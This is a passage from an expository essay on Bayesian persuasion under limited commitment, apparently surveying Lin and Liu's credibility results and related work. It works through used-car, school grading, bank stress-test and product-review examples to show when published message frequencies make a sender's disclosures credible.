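With no information, the receiver chooses a₃ and the sender gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. With full commitment, she would send one message in 70% of cases, leaving him with a belief of 0.75 that the state is high, and another in 30% of cases, leaving him with a belief of 0.25. He would respond with a₃ and a₂ (ties go her way), and she would get

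0.7 × 0.875 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.8375

This rule isn't credible. It gives a₂ to some high-state cases and a₃ to some low-state ones. Swapping the actions of one such pair raises the sender's combined payoff from 0.75 + 0.5 to 1 + 0.75.

No credible rule gives the sender more than 0.8. With two states, a comonotone outcome can have at most one action that occurs in both. Any other action occurs in only one state, so the message that leads to it reveals the state. The receiver then takes an extreme action, a₁ or a₄, and the sender gets 0. Each case she reveals this way would have given her 0.5 or 1 under a₃, so she does best to reveal nothing. She then loses her whole gain from persuasion, though in this example that gain was less than 5% of her payoff.

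Supermodular payoffs therefore don't guarantee a gain by themselves. Lin and Liu's Proposition 2 gives three conditions, each of which is enough if both payoffs are supermodular:

1. The sender strictly prefers the highest action in every state, and she would gain from persuasion under full commitment.
2. She strictly prefers the highest action in the highest state and the lowest action in the lowest state.
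3. She prefers the outcome in which the receiver learns everything to every outcome in which he learns nothing.

The first two conditions also require that the receiver has a single best action at the prior, which rules out only coincidental ties.

**The first condition.** Let a° be the receiver's best action at the prior. It can't be the highest action, because the sender would then already have what she wants and could not gain from persuasion. Suppose she gives a small share ε of the cases in the highest state their own message. When the receiver sees it, he knows that the state is the highest one and takes the highest action. (Lin and Liu assume that every action is best for him under some belief. By supermodularity, the highest action is then also best when he is certain of the highest state.) All other cases get a second message, which leaves his belief so close to the prior that a°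 is still his best action.

The sender gains on the share ε and loses nothing on the rest. Only the highest state gets the highest action, so the outcome is comonotone and therefore stable. A school could do this by giving a distinction to a few of its best students and leaving everyone else unmarked.

The proof guarantees some gain, but not the full-commitment optimum. Suppose a school has 60 strong and 60 weak students, and an employer can offer each one a job, an internship or nothing. He offers a job if the probability that the student is strong is at least 3/4, and an internship if it is at least 1/4 but below 3/4. These cutoffs are optimal for him if a strong student is worth 4 to him in a job and 3 in an internship, and a weak student is worth −4 and −1. The school gets 22 when a strong student is offered a job and 20 when a weak student is, 11 and 10 for internships, and 0 for a rejection.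 These invented numbers meet the first condition.

| Grading rule | Job | Internship | Rejection | School's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | none | 60 strong, 60 weak | none | 1,260 |
| Best credible rule | 60 strong, 20 weak | none | 40 weak | 1,720 |
| Full-commitment optimum | 45 strong, 15 weak | 15 strong, 45 weak | none | 1,905 |

The best credible rule gives the school about 71% of what it could gain from full commitment. The school can't credibly promise the rule it would choose under full commitment. Having a strong intern and a weak employee swap places would raise its payoff from 31 (11 + 20) to 32 (22 + 10), so it would be tempted to sort students more accurately than it promised. An employer who expected that would stop offering internships, since only weak students would be left as interns.

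The second condition fits a doctor and a patient who agree on aggressive treatment for the most severe illness and no treatment for a healthy person, but may disagree about cases in between. The same proof works. The sender separates a few cases in the highest state, or in the lowest state if the receiver's best action at the prior is the highest one.

**The third condition** holds because a receiver with supermodular payoffs who knows the state takes higher actions in higher states. Full disclosure is then comonotone and obedient, and so it is stable. (If he has several equally good actions in some states, the sender may first have to put them in order, which can't make her worse off.)

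Lin and Liu note that Crawford and Sobel's setting, with quadratic losses, is a special case of the third condition. As before, the sender wants an action that exceeds the true number by a bias, b. Each party's loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and the one they prefer. The sender loses b² under full disclosure and, on average, b² plus the variance of the number when the receiver has no information, so she prefers full disclosure whatever the size of her bias.

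It is also credible. If she exchanges the messages of two cases whose numbers are a distance d apart, her loss on the pair rises from 2b² to

(d − b)² + (d + b)² = 2b² + 2d²

When the share of each message is fixed, the sender can exaggerate one number only by understating another, so her bias affects both sides of the swap equally. In the version Wolitzky works through, cheap talk conveys nothing once the bias reaches 0.25. With fixed shares, she can credibly reveal every value on a grid as fine as we like, even with a much larger bias.

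### What the frequencies add to cheap talk

Cheap talk isn't enough for the school, even though it likes its strong students best. It still needs a binding rule or a fixed share of passes. Kamenica and Lin prove that a sender benefits from commitment if its best rule has to randomize, and the school's only optimal rule does, passing some weak students and failing others.

The proof starts from a cheap-talk equilibrium that gives the sender her full-commitment optimum. The first step is to show that the receiver doesn't mix between actions in such an equilibrium. If he did, both parties would have to be indifferent between those actions at the same belief. That would be a coincidence with two states, but it need not be with more. When it isn't, the sender could split the message into two that each leave the receiver indifferent, and he could take the action she prefers after each. She would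 then get more than her optimum, which is impossible.

Each message leads to one action. Without ties, the sender is never indifferent between two different actions in the same state, and under cheap talk she always sends a message that leads to the one she prefers. If she uses two messages in one state, they must therefore lead to the same action, and she can merge them. The resulting rule is still optimal and assigns each state a single message.

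The school can't meet this requirement, because it would have to be indifferent about whether a weak student gets a job, and it gains 1 if he does. Fixing the share of passes makes it indifferent. In the duality argument, the price of a pass is 1 and the price of a fail is 0. Passing a weak student is therefore worth 1 − 1 = 0 to the school, the same as failing him, while passing a strong student is worth 2 − 1 = 1. The school is willing to pass all its strong students and give the remaining passes to any 30 of the 70 weak ones. It doesn't have to choose those 30 at random, and Kamenica and Lin point out that a school can produce the same effect as random choice by grading on irrelevant attributes, such as a student's place in the alphabet.

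Commitment has some value even without randomization. Kamenica and Lin calculate that if the prosecutor could commit only to rules that treat all innocent defendants alike, she would reveal the truth and win convictions in 30% of cases. That is half her optimum but better than the zero she gets from cheap talk. A school under the same restriction would get 0.6, compared with a maximum of 0.9.

Kamenica and Lin also study a sender who can commit only to a distribution of messages, as a school does when it adopts a mandatory grading curve. They prove that if her payoff is strictly supermodular, then for almost all receiver payoffs, whenever she does better with a curve than with cheap talk, she does better still with a curve if she can randomize. A school with such a payoff that benefits from a curve will therefore give different grades to students who are alike in every relevant respect. Kamenica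 and Lin leave open whether this holds when payoffs are not supermodular.

These results assume finitely many actions, and the quadratic example shows that the assumption matters. If the receiver can choose any number as his action, his average action equals the average state under every rule. The sender therefore always loses b² from her bias and can reduce only the loss from his ignorance. Full disclosure is optimal for her under full commitment and involves no randomization, yet with a large bias she can convey nothing by cheap talk. Kamenica and Lin's argument fails here because even a small lie shifts the receiver's action slightly. She can still reach the optimum if the message shares are fixed.

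## The case that published frequencies can be worthless

The used-car and school examples differ only in the sender's payoffs. When each sender announces a 60% pass rate, the school can place 60% of its students, but the seller sells no cars.

### Why no car sells

Suppose that in some stable outcome the buyer buys the cars with a certain label. At least half of those cars must be good, or he would refuse them. But only 30% of the cars on the lot are good, so more than half of the cars under some other label are bad, and he doesn't buy those.

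The seller therefore gains 1 by swapping the labels of a good car that sells and a bad car that doesn't, and the count of each label stays the same. So the rule is not credible, and Lin and Liu conclude that no stable outcome has any sales.

The argument works for any number of labels and also rules out honest labelling. If the seller passes exactly the 30 good cars in every hundred, she earns 60. If she passes 30 bad cars instead, she sells just as many, keeps the good ones and earns 90. The buyer, who would have gained 30 from honest labels, loses 30 instead.

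This freedom hurts the seller. The buyer foresees the swap and stays away, so the seller earns 0.3 per car instead of the 1.2 she would earn under a binding rule.

Cars can still sell when the published frequencies are worthless. If 60% of the cars were good, the buyer would buy every car even without labels, and the seller would get 2 for each, the most she can get.

### Opposed incentives in general

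Lin and Liu's Proposition 1 extends the result to any number of ordered states and actions. If the sender's payoff is strictly supermodular and the receiver's is submodular, every stable outcome is a no-information outcome. (The car example fits once the order of the actions is reversed.)

For the proof, suppose that two actions occur in a stable outcome, a₁ and a higher one, a₂. Write the receiver's advantage from the lower action as

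Δ(θ) = u_R(θ, a₁) − u_R(θ, a₂)

By Lemma 1, the outcome is comonotone, so the states that get a₂ are at least as high as those that get a₁. Because the receiver's payoff is submodular, Δ never falls as the state rises. The average of Δ is therefore at least as high over the cases that get a₂ as over those that get a₁.

Obedience requires the opposite, because the receiver takes a₁ only if Δ averages at least zero over the cases assigned a₁, and takes a₂ only if Δ averages at most zero over the cases assigned a₂. Both requirements can hold only if both averages are exactly zero and he is indifferent between the two actions in every state where either occurs. The same holds for every pair of actions that occur, so they would all be equally good for him in every state. Lin and Liu assume there are no such duplicate actions, so only one action can occur, and it must be his best action at the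 prior.

The proposition does not require the two parties to want different things in every state. Both the seller and the buyer want a good car to change hands, but only the seller wants to trade a bad one. Similarly, both the school and the employer want a strong student hired, but only the school wants a weak one hired. The two examples therefore have the same pattern of preferred actions but differ in the size of the sender's gains. Any strict difference in the wrong direction, however small, is enough for the proof.

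### A buyer who randomizes

Even if the buyer chooses at random, the seller gains from a swap whenever one label sells more often than another. It remains to show that no random buying strategy can lead to a sale.

Suppose some labels give a car a better chance of selling than others. A credible rule can't give a good car a better chance than a bad one, so if any good car has the highest chance, every bad car must have it too. The labels with lower chances then contain only good cars, and the buyer would buy those for certain, which contradicts their lower chances. If no good car has the highest chance, the labels with that chance contain only bad cars. The buyer would refuse those, so their chance couldn't be the highest.

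All labels must therefore lead to a purchase with the same probability. If that probability is above zero, the buyer must believe that at least half the cars under every label are good. That's impossible when only 30% of all cars are good, so the probability is zero.

Lyu and Suen (2022), in *Information Design in Cheap Talk*, reached a similar conclusion for a different kind of sender, who publicly commits to an experiment, sees the result in private and can then report whatever she likes. Their model has two states and allows the receiver to randomize. They define a party's marginal incentive for an action as the party's payoff from that action in the higher state minus its payoff in the lower one. For the car seller, this is 2 − 2 = 0 for a sale and 1 − 0 = 1 for no sale. For the buyer, it is 2 for a purchase and 0 for no purchase. When the two parties' marginal incentives rank the actions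 in opposite orders, as they do here, the sender can't transmit any information.

The seller would report honestly only if she wanted to sell after an encouraging result and not after a discouraging one. But the more confident she is that the car is good, the less she gains from selling it, so if she wants to sell after an encouraging result, she wants to sell even more after a discouraging one.

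This supports Proposition 1 without proving it again, because the two models restrict the sender differently. Lyu and Suen's sender can change her message frequencies freely and can choose in advance how much she learns.

The paper also gives an example where randomizing helps. A policy maker wants a small carbon tax whatever the climate risk, and likes a large tax least when the risk is low. If she reports a high risk, the public randomizes between the small tax and the large one. The chance of a large tax can deter her from exaggerating, so that her reports carry information. Her incentives oppose the public's when the choice is between no tax and a small one, but agree with them when it is between no tax and a large one. The car market has only two actions, so it has no second comparison of this kind.

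### When buyers set the price

Every car in the example sells at the same fixed price, which might explain the failure, so Lin and Liu also study the market for lemons, which George Akerlof described in 1970. Buyers can't tell good cars from bad, so they offer a price based on average quality, and the owners of the best cars refuse it.

In Lin and Liu's version, a car is worth θ, a number between 0 and 1, to the seller and v(θ) to each of two buyers. The buyers' value rises with θ and always exceeds it, so every car should be sold. The buyers see the car's label and bid, while the seller, who knows θ, names the lowest price she will accept. If the higher bid meets that price, she sells at that bid. Her asking price affects only whether she sells, so she can do no better than to ask for θ.

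The buyers know that a bid of p attracts only cars worth p or less to the seller. Competition between them pushes the winning bid up to what those cars are worth on average:

p(m) = average of v(θ) over the cars with label m and θ ≤ p(m)

The price appears on both sides because it determines which cars sell, which in turn determines what buyers will pay. Lin and Liu assume that the average of v(θ) over all cars is below 1, so that some cars go unsold if the seller discloses nothing.

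In an example with invented numbers, half the cars are worth 0.2 to the seller and 0.4 to buyers, and the other half are worth 1 to the seller and 1.2 to buyers.

| | Worse cars | Better cars | Seller's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | sell at 0.4 | she keeps them, worth 1 | 0.7 |
| Honest labels | sell at 0.4 | sell at 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Swapped labels | sell at 1.2 | she keeps them, worth 1 | 1.1 |

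Without labels, the average car is worth 0.8 to buyers. The seller won't part with a better car for less than 1, so only the worse cars sell, at 0.4. With honest labels, every car sells for what it is worth to buyers. The seller would commit to honest labels if she could, because buyers break even and she collects the whole gain from trade. But if buyers see only that half the cars are labeled "better", she can swap the two labels and raise her payoff from 0.8 to 1.1. Buyers then pay 1.2 for cars worth 0.4 to them.

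Partly honest labels fail as well. A better car sells only under a label with a price of at least 1, and buyers will pay that much only if at least three quarters of the cars under it are better (0.4 + 0.8 × 3/4 = 1). Since half of all cars are worse, some of those must carry another label, under which cars sell for 0.4. The seller gains 0.6 by swapping the labels of one of these and a better car that would have sold, because she keeps a car worth 1 instead of selling one for 0.4. So she sells no better cars under any credible rule, and gets 0.7 under every one.

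The seller can still tell buyers something. Suppose she puts one label on half the cars, 70% of which are better ones, and another label on the other half, 30% of which are. Even under the first label the average value is only 0.96, so both labels lead to a price of 0.4 and the seller gains nothing by swapping labels. The same cars sell at the same price as before.

### Why credible labels can't improve on silence

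Lin and Liu's Proposition 4 is the general result. When the seller asks for exactly θ, no credible rule gives her more than the best equilibrium in which she discloses nothing.

**A common threshold.** Suppose that label A has a higher price than label B, p_A > p_B. Suppose also that some car under A is worth more than p_B to the seller, and call its value to her x. Under B there is always some car worth less than p_B to her, since the cars that sell are worth more to buyers than to her and buyers pay only their average value. The two cars bring her

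max(x, p_A) + p_B

because she sells the first or keeps it, whichever is better, and sells the second. After an exchange of labels she keeps the first car and sells the second at the higher price, which brings her x + p_A. Her gain is

min(x, p_A) − p_B

and this is always positive. In the two-type case it is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

A credible rule must therefore give labels priced above the lowest price, τ, only to cars worth τ or less to the seller. All of those cars sell. Under the cheapest label, the cars worth τ or less to her sell and the rest don't. So a car sells exactly when θ ≤ τ, whatever its label.

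**A comparison with silence.** No label has a price below τ, so the cars that sell under each label are worth at least τ to buyers on average, and so are all the cars that sell, taken together. Now suppose there are no labels, and let φ(x) be the average value to buyers of the cars worth x or less to the seller. We know that φ(τ) is at least τ, and that φ(1) is below 1 by the assumption about the average car.

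The function φ never falls as x rises, so it can't jump downwards across the line where φ(x) = x. It starts at or above that line and ends below it, so by Tarski's fixed-point theorem it meets the line at some price between τ and 1. This is an equilibrium price without labels, and at least as many cars sell at it as under the credible rule. Buyers break even in both cases, so the seller receives an average of v(θ) for each car she sells and θ for each one she keeps. More sales can only help her, so she does at least as well by saying nothing.

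Flexible prices thus don't solve the problem. If the seller could bind herself, she would now choose full disclosure instead of mixing some bad cars with the good, but she still can't convince buyers that she is being honest.

### Stress tests when a crisis is costly

A car seller cares about her own profit, but a sender with public-spirited aims can run into the same difficulty. In their 2021 draft, Lin and Liu include an application, absent from the 2022 version, in which a regulator publishes stress-test results to prevent bank runs. Two large investors each decide whether to lend to a bank or withdraw. If both lend, the bank survives. Otherwise it defaults with probability φ(θ), which falls as its soundness θ rises. The regulator's payoff is

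η(θ)(a₁ + a₂) − φ(θ)(1 − a₁a₂)L

where each a is 1 if that investor lends and 0 if he withdraws. The bank's rate of return on its funds, η(θ), rises with its soundness, and L is the welfare cost of a liquidity crisis.

An investor who withdraws gets 0. If both investors lend, each gets 1. An investor who lends alone gets r(θ), which is negative for the weakest bank and positive for the soundest. Lin and Liu's regulator plans for the worst case, in which both investors withdraw whenever that is an equilibrium. In that case, they lend only if the test result makes the expected value of r(θ) positive.

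When both investors lend instead of withdrawing, the regulator gains 2η(θ) + φ(θ)L. The first term is larger for sound banks, because they invest the money better, and the second is larger for weak banks, because they are more likely to fail without it. Lin and Liu prove that her full-commitment optimum is stable if L is low enough, and that only no-information outcomes are stable if L is high enough. Their proposition does not cover the values of L in between.

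In an invented example, strong banks have a return of 6 and a 10% chance of default without funding, while weak banks have a return of 2 and a 50% chance. If a crisis costs L, the regulator gains 12 + 0.1L by saving a strong bank and 4 + 0.5L by saving a weak one. When L is 10, these gains are 13 and 9, so she would rather pass the strong bank. When L is 100, they are 22 and 54, so she gains 32 each time she gives a strong bank's pass to a weak one. The number of passes stays the same, so investors cannot detect the swap. They therefore have the most reason to ignore test results from a regulator who most fears a crisis.

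This result depends heavily on the investors' pessimism. In the model, it is always an equilibrium for both to lend, since each then gets 1 instead of 0. If they expected each other to lend, every bank would get its money without any test. Even after a false pass, they lose nothing if both lend, because the weak bank then survives. The tests matter only because each investor fears being the only lender, so the application fits best where that fear is strong.

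### Communication can also fail when incentives agree

Opposed incentives are sufficient but not necessary to make the frequencies worthless. In the four-action example with a prior of 0.6, both payoffs are strictly supermodular, yet the credibility requirement still removes the sender's whole gain from persuasion. That gain was less than 0.04, but the loss can be much larger if her payoffs are changed.

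Suppose that the second action now pays her 10 in both states. The first and fourth actions cost her 100, or 101 if the action is the wrong extreme for the state. The third action and the receiver's payoffs stay as they were. Her payoff is still strictly supermodular. With no information she still gets 0.8. With full commitment she can send one message in 60% of cases, which leaves the receiver with a belief of 0.5 and leads to the second action. Another message, in the remaining 40%, leaves him with a belief of 0.75 and leads to the third. She then gets

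0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.875 = 6.35

As in the original example, this rule isn't credible because both messages mix high and low states. A credible rule can have only one mixed message, and revealing the state now lowers her payoff by 100 each time. Her best option is therefore to say nothing, which loses the entire 5.55 she would gain from commitment.

Like the school whose students could get internships, the sender is tempted to be more accurate than she promised. A receiver who anticipates this chooses extreme actions, which the sender can't accept.

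### When the sender chooses the facts

So far the receiver has known how many cases are in each state. Lin and Liu's 2021 draft points out a further difficulty when the sender chooses the state, such as her level of effort. Suppose a contractor promises to do 80 of every 100 jobs carefully and to report which ones. Her client sees 80 reports of careful work and 20 of hasty work, and pays more for the jobs reported as careful. The contractor can do all 100 jobs hastily and still send the same reports. Unlike the car seller, she doesn't need to move a report from one job to another, because she can change the jobs themselves. A client who anticipates this will ignore her reports, and she then has no reason to work carefully.

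### Warranties and outside certification

Lin and Liu suggest that their results help explain why schools can rely on their own grades, while car dealers turn to warranties and third-party certification. They don't test this explanation with data from either industry, but the used-car example shows how both remedies could work.

Suppose the seller uses no labels and promises to pay the buyer 4/7 for every car that turns out to be bad. Out of a hundred cars, the buyer gains 30 on the good ones, loses 70 on the bad ones and gets back 70 × 4/7 = 40. He breaks even, so he is willing to buy them all. The seller collects 200 and pays out 40, which leaves her with 1.6 per car, more than the 1.2 she could get from a binding labelling rule. She earns more because the labelling rule left 40 bad cars unsold, and selling a bad car creates a net gain: she gains 2 and the buyer loses only 1.

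If the seller instead has to pay a third party a fine of 1 for each bad car she sells, she gains 1 from selling either kind of car. She then has no reason to swap labels, so the rule that passes 60% of the cars becomes credible. Under this rule she earns 0.9 per car after the fines, compared with 0.3 if nothing sells. Both the warranty and the fine require someone to establish after the sale which cars were bad, so they are of little use when quality stays hidden or the seller has disappeared by the time a defect shows.

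Certification instead has someone other than the seller label the cars. An inspector who earns a flat fee doesn't care which cars sell, so her payoff is state-independent and any obedient rule is credible for her. Paying her for each pass would also preserve credibility if buyers can see the number of passes, because swapping labels between cars changes neither that number nor her pay.

*Persuasion in Lemons Markets* (Di Giovan Paolo and Higueras, 2025) shows what such an outsider could achieve in a competitive lemons market. A designer, such as a platform or a regulator, commits to a public signal about quality. Prices satisfy the same kind of condition as in Lin and Liu's market, and full disclosure is optimal if the designer cares only about efficiency. In the paper's two-type example, three quarters of the products are worth nothing to buyers and cost 1/8 to produce, and the rest are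 worth 1 and cost 1/2. Without a signal nothing trades, because the average quality of 1/4 doesn't cover the better producers' costs, and buyers pay nothing once those producers leave. Full disclosure lets the better quarter trade. If the designer instead pools each better product with one worse product, the average quality in the pool is 1/2, which covers everyone's costs, and half of all products trade.

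Di Giovan Paolo and Higueras assume that the designer can commit, but a platform that earned the same fee on every trade could use this pooling rule without commitment. Everything in the pool trades and nothing else does, so the platform's income depends only on the size of the pool, which buyers can check.

The remedy works only while the certifier's interests stay separate from the seller's. The car seller gains 1 each time a good car that passed is swapped with a bad car that failed, so she could offer an inspector almost that much to make the swap. The rule that passes 60 cars in a hundred allows 30 such swaps, worth 30 in total to the seller. An inspector on a flat fee loses nothing by accepting the offer unless she risks a penalty or the loss of her reputation.

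## The case that everything depends on which statistic is published

So far the receiver has seen only the share of each message. Lin and Liu end their paper by noting that the receiver may see more, such as how the sender treats some of the states, or less, such as a school's average grade without the distribution. A different statistic gives the sender different ways to cheat without being detected, so the same rule can be credible under one statistic and not under another.

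The definition of credibility needs only a small change. Let T(λ) be whatever the public learns about the rule λ. The sender's hidden deviations are then

D_T(λ) = {λ′ : λ′ has state shares μ₀ and T(λ′) = T(λ)}

and λ is credible, given the receiver's responses, if no rule in this set pays her more. Under full commitment the set contains only λ, and under cheap talk it contains every rule. The message shares lie in between, as would a count of successive pairs of messages or the results of checking individual items.

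Publishing an extra number can only remove hidden deviations, so every rule that was credible stays credible and the sender's best stable outcome can't get worse. In the used-car example, the totals leave only one number free, the number of good cars that passed. If buyers also knew how many good cars failed, they could work out how many good cars passed, and the seller would earn 1.2 per car instead of 0.3. Larger problems leave more numbers free. With n states and m messages, there are (n − 1)(m − 1) of them, which is 16 for five quality levels and five grades.

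### When only the average grade is public

An invented example shows what can go wrong when the public sees less than the share of each message. A school has 40 strong and 60 weak students and gives them A's, B's and C's, worth 4, 3 and 2 points. As in the earlier internship example, the employer offers a student a job if the probability that the student is strong is at least 3/4, an internship if it is at least 1/4 but below 3/4, and nothing otherwise. The school gets 5 for each job and 2 for each internship, whether the student is strong or weak.

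| Grade | Strong | Weak | Employer's response | School's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | Job | 200 |
| B | 10 | 30 | Internship | 80 |
| C | 0 | 20 | Rejection | 0 |

The school's total is 280 and its average grade is 3.2. The school's payoff does not depend on the state, so this rule is credible if the school publishes the share of each grade.

Now suppose the school publishes only the average. It can replace the 40 B's with 20 A's and 20 C's. An A and a C are worth 6 points together, the same as two B's, so the average stays at 3.2. But an A and a C bring the school 5, while two B's bring it 4, so its total rises to 300. If it picks the new A students at random from those who should have received B's, only 35 of the 60 A students are strong. An employer who knew this would offer them internships instead of jobs.

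The prices on messages explain the difference. Each grade can have its own price when the share of each grade is fixed, but when only the average is fixed, there is a single price per grade point, so the steps from C to B and from B to A must have the same price. A rule that uses all three grades and leads to these three responses is therefore credible only if the school values the two steps equally. Here they are worth 2 and 3, so the school gains by turning pairs of B's into an A and a C, which leaves the average unchanged. If an internship brought more than 2.5, the school would instead turn A's and C's into B's.

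The school can avoid the problem by using only two grades, because the average then determines the share of each. This doesn't lower its payoff, since its full-commitment optimum uses only two grades. In that optimum, 30 students get the higher grade and a job, and 70 get the lower grade and an internship. Three quarters of the first group and one quarter of the second are strong, and the school gets 290.

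### Reviewers who follow fixed rules

Zhang (2026), in *Persuasion Through Reviewers*, studies a seller who leaves the reporting to reviewers. She can influence what kinds of people review her product, for example by choosing who gets a free sample. Buyers read the reviews but know little about who wrote them. A "verified purchase" label shows that a reviewer bought the product, but not whether he praises everything he buys.

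In the model, each reviewer knows the state and follows a fixed map from states to messages. With two states and two messages, there are four possible maps:

| Type of reviewer | If the product is good | If the product is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Recommends it | Pans it |
| Contrarian | Pans it | Recommends it |
| Flatterer | Recommends it | Recommends it |
| Critic | Pans it | Pans it |

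The seller chooses the mix of types, and a buyer meets one reviewer at random, so the mix takes the place of randomization. To copy the prosecutor's rule, the seller uses 4/7 faithful reviewers and 3/7 flatterers. Every good product then gets a recommendation, and so do 3/7 of the bad ones. Zhang proves that with n states and n messages, a seller who has all nⁿ types can reproduce any reporting rule. If buyers could see the exact mix, the seller would have full commitment.

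But buyers see only a coarse statistic. The types fall into groups, which Zhang calls observational cells, and buyers learn each cell's total share but not its composition. Within a cell, the seller can secretly substitute one type for another. Zhang assumes that her payoff depends only on what buyers do, so each message m has a value v(m) to her. The value of a reviewer type is then

Σ p(ω) × v(message that this type sends in state ω), summed over the states

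where p(ω) is the probability of state ω. She fills every cell with its most valuable type, or with any mix of types that tie for first place.

Zhang calls a rule admissible if it survives these substitutions. One can test this in three steps:

1. Work out how buyers respond to each message under the rule, and so what each message is worth to the seller.
2. Find the most valuable type or types in each cell.
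3. Check whether some mix of only these types produces the rule.

The message values in the first step depend on the rule, so changing the rule can change which types the seller is tempted to use.

### Why state-independent payoffs no longer guarantee credibility

Suppose 30% of products are good and a seller, in the prosecutor's position, gets 1 for each sale. If buyers trust recommendations, her average payoff per product is 1 with a flatterer, 0.7 with a contrarian, 0.3 with a faithful reviewer and 0 with a critic.

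Suppose one cell of the published statistic pools flatterers with critics, and buyers see the shares of the other two types. The seller prefers flatterers to critics, and her rule already calls for flatterers, so it is admissible. If the cell instead pools faithful reviewers with flatterers, she replaces all the faithful reviewers with flatterers, which leaves the published statistic unchanged. Every product then gets a recommendation, and the rule fails.

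The sender's payoff is state-independent in both cases, but this protected the prosecutor's credibility only because the number of "guilty" labels was fixed. Here, replacing the faithful reviewers raises the share of recommendations from 60% to 100%, and buyers who see only the cell totals don't notice. Zhang shows that Lin and Liu's result holds again if the published statistic is the message distribution.

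The same test works for the used-car seller, although her payoff depends on the state. To keep her good cars and sell bad ones in their place, she would need contrarians. If buyers can see that there are none, and that 4/7 of reviewers are faithful, all she can do is replace flatterers with critics, which would cost her sales. Her rule is therefore credible and earns her 1.2 per car. The verdicts on the two sellers, when each uses the prosecutor's rule and recommendations are the good sign, are:

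| What buyers see | Seller who cares only about sales | Used-car seller |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each message | Credible | Not credible |
| Cell totals, with flatterers and critics pooled | Credible | Credible |
| Cell totals, with faithful reviewers and flatterers pooled | Not credible | Not credible |
| Cell totals, with faithful reviewers and contrarians pooled | Not credible | Not credible |

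Rescuing the used-car market as in the second row requires a lot of information, because someone has to know which products are good to tell a contrarian from a faithful reviewer. Flatterers and critics are easier to spot because they give every product the same rating. A platform that separated only those two types would end up in the last row, where both sellers replace faithful reviewers with contrarians because most products are bad.

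Putting faithful reviewers and contrarians in the same cell creates another difficulty if buyers don't know what the seller believes. She prefers faithful reviewers if she thinks her product is probably good and contrarians if she thinks it is probably bad, so buyers would have to know her belief to work out which type she has used. This problem doesn't arise when flatterers share a cell with critics, because she prefers flatterers whatever she believes.

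### The price of a randomizing buyer

When a rule isn't admissible, buyers who randomize can sometimes restore it. In one of Zhang's examples, a product is good with probability 0.4, and the seller's profit depends on how confident buyers are:

| Buyers' probability that the product is good | Seller's payoff |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | −2 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0 |
| Above 0.7 | 2 |

Zhang considers a product that is easy to copy. Moderate confidence attracts competitors, who drive profit to zero. Only high confidence makes buyers care more about quality than price. At each cutoff, buyers are indifferent between the responses on either side.

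With full commitment, the seller would leave buyers with a belief of 0.7 in 40% of cases and 0.2 in the other 60%. If indifferent buyers choose what she prefers, her expected payoff is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4.

Suppose that faithful reviewers and flatterers share a cell. If a recommendation is the good sign, the rule requires faithful reviewers, but the sender replaces them with flatterers to get more recommendations. She could instead use mostly contrarians, which makes a negative review the good sign. The rule then requires some flatterers, who never write negative reviews, but she replaces them with faithful reviewers, who write them about bad products. Her optimum therefore fails in both versions. Without randomization, the best she can do is about 0.75.

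Suppose she now uses 70% contrarians, 20% faithful reviewers and 10% flatterers. A pan leaves buyers' belief at exactly 0.7, where they are indifferent between a response worth 2 to her and one worth nothing. If they choose each half the time, a pan is worth 1 to her on average, the same as a recommendation, so she gains nothing by changing the mix to get more or fewer pans. Her payoff is 1, more than 0.75 but less than 1.4.

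Zhang proves that when randomization by buyers restores a full-commitment optimum that would otherwise be inadmissible, it always lowers the seller's payoff, provided that the rule uses every message. The optimum assumes that indifferent buyers choose what the seller likes best, and randomizing can remove her temptation only by making some message less valuable to her. The remedy also looks fragile, since buyers must mix in exactly the right proportions although they gain nothing by doing so.

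### Which reviewers to reveal

Buyers don't need to see the share of every type. Pick any one message. Zhang proves that it is enough to reveal separately the types that use this message in at least one state, provided that the seller may choose what each message stands for. With three states and three messages, there are 27 types, of which 19 use the chosen message and 8 never do. Those 8 can stay pooled. The fraction that can stay pooled is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which rises from a quarter when n is 2 towards about 37%. (With only two states the saving is empty, because anyone who knows three of the four shares can calculate the last.)

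The proof shows that the seller never needs the pooled types. In each state the message probabilities add up to 1, so over n states they add up to n, and at least one of the n messages must have a total of 1 or more. Take one such message as the chosen message. For each state, draw an arc whose length is the probability of this message in that state, and lay the arcs end to end around a circle of circumference 1. Because their lengths total at least 1, they cover the circle. Pick a random point on the circle and give the chosen message to every state whose arc contains it. For each remaining state, draw one of the other messages in proportion to its original probability in that state. Each draw produces a reviewer type that uses the chosen message at least once, and the draws together reproduce the rule. The seller can therefore leave the pooled cell empty, and buyers can see that it is empty.

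A regulator who knows more about the seller can reveal less. With two states, a regulator who knows either the intended rule or which message the seller prefers can find two types that can safely share a cell. Guessing the seller's preference wrong can leave only uninformative rules admissible. Zhang therefore recommends revealing the categories that do the most damage when hidden. He sees this approach in the US Federal Trade Commission's rules on reviews, which don't expect firms to investigate everyone who might endorse a product.

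This advice holds only if reviewers never respond to incentives. If a flatterer turned critical once the platform started counting flatterers, the published shares would be misleading.

### Limits on the sender other than a public statistic

The used-car seller can also be used to compare models that restrict the sender in other ways. Several of these models assume that the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state. The seller's payoff does, but she prefers a sale whatever the car's quality, so their restrictions are easy to apply to her.

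In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022), the receiver can check the announced rule but not whether a particular report followed it. With some probability, the sender secretly replaces the report with one of her choice. The paper's example is a central bank whose reports influence how much a firm invests. If the bank always resists political pressure, the country's leader can obtain an average investment of 3/2. If it resists with probability 2/3, her best choice is to commission a fully honest report, which yields 4/3. If that probability is any lower, investment drops to 1, the level without any report.

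Whenever the car seller can override a report, she would pass the car. Buyers accept passed cars as long as no more than 3/7 of the bad ones pass. If she can override at most 3/7 of the reports, she can make the official test strict enough to compensate, and she still earns 1.2. If she can override more than that, too many bad cars pass even with a fully accurate test, and nothing sells. Cars can therefore sell in this model, unlike in Lin and Liu's.

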